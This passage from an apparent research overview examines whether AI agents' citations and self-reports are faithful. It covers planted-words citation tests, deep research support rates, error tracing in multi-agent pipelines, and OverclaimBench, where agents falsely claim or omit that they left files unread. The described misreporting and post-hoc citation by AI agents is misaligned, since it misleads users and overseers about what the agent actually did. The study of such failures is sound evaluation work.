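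If the agent discloses its sources only on request, the buyer sees the original two-sentence recommendation and can ask where the figures came from. This keeps the text short and works for an auditor, who knows what to ask. It works less well for the buyer, since nothing in "Expected cost: €10,000" suggests that the price is two months old. Disclosure on request also depends on good records, because by January the ECB page will show a newer rate and the agent's context from November may be gone. Without a saved trace, the model could produce a plausible account of what it had probably read.

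Directive 206 combines elements of all three. Analysts use endnotes to cite each source their analysis depends on and descriptors to point out information much older than its publication date, and agencies keep the fully sourced version on file. The purchasing agent could similarly put the price and stock dates in its recommendation, so the buyer can check them before deciding whether to call the supplier. It could also link to the exchange rate and the 550 target and save the trace for at least a year.

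## Does a citation point to the passage the model used?

An intelligence analyst has normally read a document before citing it, but a language model may cite a passage that played no part in its answer, which is called post-rationalization. Researchers can't detect this from the answer alone, so they alter the model's input or examine its internal workings.

### The planted-words test

Wallat and colleagues published the first version of this test in December 2024. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The team then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

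Command R+ often cited the altered passage. Among answers that repeated the original phrase, it cited that passage 12% of the time when the phrase was in a random passage, 57% when it was in a relevant passage that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when it was in a relevant passage that the first answer had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with smaller models and a control. Their main version has four steps:

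1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks four consecutive words from one of those sentences, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, with the same instructions.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

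In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article on Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still available and supported the claim.

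### Why the test needs a control

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the extra words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which that happens:

> Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words. The second is the share when it doesn't. The difference, Attr, is the effect of the planted words on how often the model cites the passage.

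In the main version, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always chooses its most probable next token, so it reproduces its original answer, which did not cite that passage. On one dataset, the citations in 52 of 371 sentences switched to the altered passage with the planted words and none did without them, so Attr is 14.0 percentage points.

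In another version, the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If researchers count any citation of that passage anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the program chose the passage for being cited. Planting the words made some of those citations disappear, so the rate in the new answers is 79% to 90%, and Attr is negative, between −10.4 and −21.1 points. The raw rates are high because of how the program chose the passages, so they aren't evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

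A stricter count of the same cases, limited to the sentence that supplied the planted words, gives a positive effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure, from a similar version, also concerned citations for the planted phrase, so the new control does not simply cancel it.

The main version's rates are still far below the original 57%. One possible reason is that Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite both the altered passage and the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The models and the length of the planted phrases also differed.

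### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training search agents to find correct answers also makes their citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had built from it using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a question many times, a program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and training makes the behavior that led to correct answers more likely.

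All four models received the same five passages for each question and could not run their own searches. The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words in the main version. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
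| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the three Wikipedia datasets, 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight, switched for the original model. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, perhaps because of its web text or its longer answers, so no single rate describes the model in general.

Search-R1 and ReSearch show no clear change from the original model. R-Search has a higher rate than the original model on all four datasets, but only the three-point rise on RAGTruth is statistically significant. That rise was not significant when the researchers planted the words in an unrelated passage instead.

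Training changed so little because the reward depends on the final answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search, but not on which source the agent cites. An agent that answers "Heath Ledger" gets the same reward whether it cites the cartoon or the article on Ledger.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, such as a fall from 14% to 7% on Natural Questions. It could easily have missed a fall to 11%, so the evidence rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other effects of further training, because it had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

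Some developers do reward citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose reward depends partly on whether a second model rates the cited text as fully, partly or not at all supporting each claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes rewarding search agents for facts that their cited pages support and that connect to the final answer. These rewards discourage citing the cartoon, but a model still gets the full reward if it produces an answer from memory and then finds a page that supports it.

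Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model during training whenever it cites a passage because of words planted there. This would take few resources, but the model might learn only to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite sources it did not use.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models more directly to report what influenced their answers. They asked each question with a piece of outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, and then four times without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. The model was trained to end its answer by naming any influential information, or to write "none". They scored models on balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model credits influential information and how often it correctly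 leaves out the rest. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure. Training raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90.

### Inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, from June 2026, examines what determines whether Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. Each layer of a model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some activations from one run into another to see which ones change the output.

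The researchers ran each question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the other an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. Just after the answer, the researchers compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens: an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, and a full stop. They then swapped activations between the runs and measured how much of the difference each swap accounted for:

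> Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. A result of 0 means copying an activation from the relevant run changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

One influential position was the word "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activation there was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The activation appears to encode whether the name has already occurred in the document, and later layers combine this signal with others. Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions, could remove more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Citing therefore seems to need several signals at once.

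The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. If the model cited the document because it took the answer from there, they would probably have mattered more. The study suggests that the model may cite and answer in parallel, using a shortcut such as matching names to choose the citation. But the study did not trace how the model produced the answer, so it can't show how much the two processes overlap.

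Name matching could explain the Heath Ledger case, because the cartoon passage already mentioned Batman and the Joker, and the planted words added the actor's name. This is speculation, since the two studies used different models.

The researchers could also make the model cite more or less often. Multiplying the output of components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of a set of components necessary for citation by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across the full dataset, increasing citation also produced slightly more citations of irrelevant documents. In a harder test with several documents per question, increasing citation raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. These changes affect how readily the model cites, but they do not make it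 base its answer on the document.

### What a moved citation proves

Even if the citation moves to the cartoon, the original citation of the Ledger article may have been faithful. The model may have taken the answer from the article in the first run and cited a different passage in the second because the input had changed. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer, an assumption they did not verify.

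Khan and Bhuyan suggest that the model may instead be clumsily following its instructions when it cites the altered passage. It was told to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, and that position alone might make the model more likely to cite it.

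A citation that doesn't move also proves little, because a model can answer from memory and then cite the passage that best matches its answer. The roughly 86% of Natural Questions citations that did not move may therefore not all be faithful. The test shows that a few copied words can redirect a citation, so a citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false number relied on the passages, while one that gives the original number relied on memory. When the passages said that the first iPhone came out in 1967, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that year and cited them. The answer was wrong,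 but the citation was faithful because the model had used the passages it cited.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the test could classify came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate was 8.2%, and all 35 of its answers from memory carried a citation. An earlier version of the test put the rate at 18.7%, mostly because the researchers had left the true number in passage titles, where the model could read it.

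This test also has a weakness, since a model that correctly rejects an absurd date might have relied on the passage if the date had been right. The rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

### From small models to frontier agents

Apart from Command R+, the models in these tests have at most 14 billion parameters, and all of them receive their passages in advance. A frontier agent chooses its own searches and may read dozens of pages before it answers, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to such agents.

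It isn't clear that larger models would solve the problem. Within the Qwen family, Abbas and colleagues found that answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. But in about a quarter of all cases, the largest model reported the false number, gave the true one and warned that the source might be wrong, which the smaller models almost never did. A stronger model may rely more on memory and also be better at telling the reader about a conflict.

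Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had influenced its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing would give about 11%, since each question had about nine documents, so the model did better than chance but was usually wrong. On average, the documents barely changed its answers, so the "most influential" one may often have had only slightly more influence than the others.

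Frontier models also have trouble reporting what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven of them on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The models reported whether the suggestion had changed their answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine models credited it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of suggestions that had made no difference. This is indirect evidence about citations, because the study tested users' suggestions rather than web pages.

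In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved the web searches that GPT-5.4, a frontier agent, had run for everyday questions, and found pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They then replayed each search with one page rewritten either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the plain one. So layout affects which source a frontier agent credits, even when the evidence is much the same, but the study did not measure which page the agent used.

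When Selvam and Ghosh repeated runs without changing anything, whether the agent cited a page changed 15% of the time, which is about as large as the planting effect on Natural Questions. A planted-words test on such an agent would need many runs with and without the planted words, or random variation could look like post-rationalization. Their method of replaying saved searches would make that test possible.

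In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific documents per question. The models were good at picking the relevant documents, but a third model judged that the cited ones supported only 42% and 53% of their claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models mostly answered from memory. However, the test measured whether the cited documents supported the claims, not whether the models used them, and an unsupported claim could also come from misreading a document. The test also covered only 47 questions and relied on a single AI judge.

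### Is a correct citation enough?

For a single claim that the reader will actually verify, such as the $29.00 on the supplier's price list, a correct citation is enough.

But a citation that follows copied words may be wrong. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opened the altered cartoon passage would find the claim's wording and be reassured. A hurried reader might be, but a careful one probably wouldn't, since "Heath Ledger plays the" makes no sense at the end of a plot summary. On the open web, a page that repeats the right phrase could likewise attract a citation without supporting the claim.

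Software may not catch this. Abbas and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the altered passages, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing answers given from memory from those based on the passages. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so there is no mismatch to find. That explains why checks fail on ordinary passages but not why this one failed, because the cited passages never contained the year that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave from memory. A person comparing the two years would have seen the conflict, but the checker missed it.

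They also tried to detect answers from memory by measuring how much the passages changed the model's predictions for the disputed number. This worked better than checking for support, but at best 45% of the warnings were right. If a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, warnings are worthwhile only when the share that are right exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two are equally bad, more than half must be right, so the method isn't good enough to use. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, so warnings could make sense where a wrong source would do serious harm.

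Even a correct citation doesn't show the buyer what else influenced the recommendation. Suppose the agent also read a November email quoting $32.00. If it settled on $29.00 from memory and then looked for a matching document, the price list would match whatever the email said. A faithful citation could also leave out the email, but it would at least show that the price list had affected the answer. *ProvenAI* reports a case in which the citations passed every check, although one cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. That count probably overstates the problem, because the method is designed to label about half of all documents influential and counts changes in wording as influence.

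Faithfulness also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. If the supplier withdraws its October list, the company will want to find every order that relied on it. A search for orders that cite the list will miss any order for which the agent used the list's price but cited another document.

An agent can reduce the risk by claiming only what the buyer can check. The buyer can check "The supplier's 1 October list shows $29.00" by opening the list, but can't confirm "I took the price from the supplier's list" that way, because it is a claim about the agent's own processing. The two kinds of claim can also need different citations. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues used for training, a model that can name Berlin as the capital of Germany without a source should report that it relied on none, but a reader who wants to check the fact still needs a link.

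## Do the pages cited in deep research reports support the claims?

A buyer can check whether a page supports a claim by reading it, but checking a supplier comparison with eighty links would take hours. Most buyers would open a few links, see that the pages are about filter cartridges, and move on. They would notice dead links and pages on the wrong subject, which are rare in reports by leading models, but would miss the common failure, a relevant page that does not contain the claim.

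### From search to cited report

A deep research agent searches the web and writes a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three actions the agent can take: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, then writes the report from what it has collected.

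An agent can make errors at every stage. It may rely on a search excerpt without opening the page, or favor the sources it found first and ignore later ones that contradict them. If the pages leave out something it needs, it may fill the gap from its training.

### Three checks on each citation

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. Each model searched the web and wrote a cited report. A program split the reports into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. Each citation then went through three checks:

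1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

An AI judge made the second and third checks. Suppose a report says that a supplier charges $27.50 per cartridge on orders above 500, and cites the supplier's product page. If the page describes the cartridge but gives no bulk price, the citation passes the first two checks and fails the third.

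The table shows the results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
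| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other three, which Onweller and colleagues class as open-source, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. The pages cited in those reports supported 24% to 51% of the claims.

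Newer versions did not reliably do better. Support fell from 77% to 54% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it rose from 52% to 59% between the two Sonnet models. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each model probably answered far fewer than the 130 questions in the pool. The shares of questions that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

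### What counts as unsupported

The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link would fail, so a score of 48% does not mean that 52% of the claims were false.

Several features of the test could also make the scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the writer meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the others would fail. For the relevance check, the program cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether they did the same for the support check. If they did, a price near the bottom of a long page would have counted as missing.

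The program also fetched the pages after the agent had finished. If a supplier raised its price from $29.00 to $32.00 in between, an accurate report of the old price would fail the check. With a saved copy of the page, or at least the date the agent read it, a checker could tell a changed page from a mistake.

The judge may also have made errors. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with people. If it rejected one in five of the claims that the cited page did support, and accepted no unsupported ones, the true share of GPT-5.4's claims that were supported would be about 60% instead of 48%. Two in five claims would still lack support from the cited page.

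### Wrong page or no page

A cited page may not support a claim because the agent linked to the wrong one of its sources, or because none of its sources supports the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed an audit that separates these cases. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. There were 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

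For each answer, the audit builds two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. The other marks which sources support it, according to an AI judge that compares every statement with every source. Two of the audit's eight measures come from comparing the grids:

> Citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations
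>
> Citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all statement–source pairs with support

In the worked example, an answer contains seven citations, four of which support their statements. The second grid has ten marks, each showing that a listed source supports a statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. If a statement's row in the second grid is empty, no listed source supports it, so citing a different source from the list would not help.

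| Deep research system | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support from any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. The 40% probably comes from their text, which lists Gemini at 40.3%, while their table lists it at 50.3%. GPT-5's ordinary web search mode scored lower, at 31.4%.

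The two columns can diverge because accuracy covers only the citations a system gives. Perplexity gave about one citation for every five statements, so most of its statements weren't counted in the accuracy score. A buyer who checked only the linked sentences would judge the whole report too favorably.

The highest figures in the last column need caution. On 100 test cases, the judge's decisions correlated with human ones at only 0.62. The audit also could not load about 15% of the pages, often because of paywalls, and left them out, so a statement supported only by a paywalled page could count as unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark, ReportBench, that deals with this by checking uncited statements separately against the web.

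Long source lists were a poor guide to which sources a report used. You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls and measured how many claims the cited pages supported.

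| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of these two falls, so it is also in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost almost four-fifths of its starting score, and Opus lost a little over a quarter. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92% throughout, so a quick look at the links would not have revealed the decline.

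GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 after that. Opus declined gradually up to 50 calls and then nearly leveled off.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They say the model is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page as it collects more pages. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. A model limited to two tool calls can read very little, so it may write a short report that stays close to one or two pages. With 150 calls, it may make more specific claims or combine several pages in a sentence that no single page supports.

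The paper also does not give the number of claims at each depth, so the percentages don't show how many supported claims each report contained. For example, 78.6% could be 11 claims out of 14, and 16.7% could be 20 out of 120. The longer search would then have produced nine more supported claims, but 100 unsupported ones instead of three. A researcher who checks every claim might accept that, but a buyer who has to act on the report probably shouldn't.

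A simple effect of depth doesn't fully explain the main test's results either. The leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls in that test, yet the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 48% of its claims, more than at any limit of 10 or more calls in the depth experiment. Different questions or instructions may explain the gap. I trust the direction of the effect, which appears in both models, more than its size.

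If overload is the cause, dividing the reading among several agents might help, since each would read fewer pages. Many deep research systems already do this, but citations can get lost each time one agent passes its findings to another.

### Where the chain breaks

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

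Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, using GPT-5 mini as the judge:

1. The judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the agent has made something up.
2. The judge sets aside passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on unsourced material.
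3. The judge looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the agent dropped them. If they do not cover the passages it needed, the citations are insufficient.

To explain an error in the final report, the method first checks the orchestrator. If the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly, the method checks the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. It uses the pages saved in the trace, so later changes to a website cannot affect the result.

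Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per role for each question. The table shows how often each role introduced an error.

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | No such role | 61.6% | No such role |
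| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copying text from a page led to fairly few errors. Summarizing one page at a time, as the searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit do, also led to fairly few. AI-Q's searcher summarizes up to three pages together, and its error rate was far higher. The systems also use different models, so the number of pages may not be the only reason.

One of AI-Q's errors began with a searcher's summary about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher wrote that the office would share tracking data through joint databases, but this plan wasn't in any of the retrieved pages. The later agents added no new errors, but the researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator passed both on to the reader.

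In another case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator left out the citation when it paraphrased the note. An observation date could be lost in the same way, although Hirsch and colleagues did not track dates.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations and the rest were fabrications. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model in every role, 95% of the errors in the final reports were fabrications, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it.

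These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's responsibility. The method works backwards and stops at the first mistake, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The judge's labels are also imperfect, matching those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two small repairs to AI-Q separately. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller. Still, the first repair suggests that it would be sensible to give the last agent the original wording with its source, and the date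 if there is one, so that it does not depend on another agent's retelling.

### When the cited page is out of date

None of these tests checks whether a supported claim is still true, so a claim that is years out of date can pass if it matches its source.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, includes such a case. Journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as news assistants, which answer questions more briefly than deep research agents. In one answer about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. If the article reported the trial as current, the citation would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, but adding "2006" to the sentence would have shown readers that the information was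 old.

The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current Pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Including a date in the text doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. The question about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll was among the most error-prone, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different stages of a developing story. If each figure had a date, readers could see that two death tolls came from different days and didn't necessarily conflict.

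The study also supports the findings on citations, and it didn't rely on an AI judge. The journalists rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the assistants and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 15% for Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to its work, perhaps because the questions asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, but their examples are specific enough for others to check.

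In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. For a more recent report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots still sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Some questions were about voter ID and asylum support, where an outdated answer can mislead people about their rights.

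## Do agents say truthfully which files they read?

If a purchasing agent writes that it compared all 240 supplier quotations, a buyer can confirm this only from the trace, the record of what the agent did. The buyer can verify a price by opening the supplier's list, but opening a few quotations doesn't show whether the agent compared them all.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models' claims about which files they read with the models' traces. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review and then checks its final report against its tool calls. An agent overclaims if it reports work that its trace shows it did not do.

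Every task in OverclaimBench can be completed, unlike in some earlier tests, which broke a tool or withheld a file so that the agent could not finish. All the files for a task fit into each proprietary model's context at once, and the largest set takes up 76% of the smallest model's limit.

### Five reviews with planted defects

| Task | Files | What the agent delivers | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
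| Security audit | 100 | A brief on the risks of a billing service | 4, including stored card numbers that the service returns in full |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | A brief on the security of a company's cloud configuration | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check | 221 | A decision on whether a payments service is ready for release | 4, including a batch function that checks permission only for the first account |
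| Proof review | 240 | A judgment on whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready to sign off | 3 incorrect steps |
| Sprint planning | 519 | A work plan for a software team | 3, including a nightly backup that reports success while failing |

The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped their review. The proprietary models ran in their developers' software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

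The defects show whether the unread files mattered. Before running any agent, the researchers recorded every line needed to identify each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they removed the defect.

### What counts as reading a file

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file entered the agent's context. A search that returned one such line was enough, but a filename in a directory listing was not. Files that subagents read for the main agent also counted.

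This rule is generous because it counts a run as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it didn't see every line. In one such run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of the lines. Agents saw every unique line in only 19.3% of all runs. The benchmark therefore detects false claims of having read files the agent never touched, but not exaggerated claims about how thoroughly it read the others.

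Under this rule, the program can also wrongly count a file as untouched when an agent has seen only lines that the file shares with others, such as a standard header. Even then, a claim to have read the whole file would be false.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged each run that left a file untouched. It read the agent's final message, any saved report, and the list of touched and untouched files, then chose one of three labels.

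| Label | What the agent wrote | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you" | It had opened all 74 |
| Omission | GPT-5.6-terra said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" | It had never opened 85 of them |
| Explicit overclaim | Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs in full | It had opened one |

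The statement in the omission example is true, because software can compile a module without putting its text into the agent's context. But most readers would assume the agent had read all 221. The prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so an answer that didn't mention the 85 unread files was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims misleading. When they repeated each judgment eight times, the judge gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Most disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, so they don't affect the combined rate. The judge is therefore consistent, but a person might choose different labels.

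### How often the reports were misleading

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have completed the review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete.

The table shows seven of the twelve models. The middle columns give shares of all runs, and the last column gives the share of incomplete runs that had a misleading report.

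| Model | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading when incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
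| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 misled readers at almost the same rate, but Fable usually made a false claim, while Grok usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read. A rule that prohibited only false statements would make Grok look much better, even though Grok's readers would be just as unaware of the unread files.

An agent's claim of full coverage was poor evidence that it had touched every file. Agents falsely claimed full coverage 409 times. Even if the agents in all 366 runs that did touch every file had also claimed it, only 47% of the claims would have been true. The claim was also a poor guide to how much an agent had missed, since agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material made it about as often as those that had seen nearly all of it.

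These rates come from long, tedious reviews, so they are more relevant to an agent reviewing hundreds of contracts than to one looking up a stock count, a price and an exchange rate. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

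### What the unread files contained

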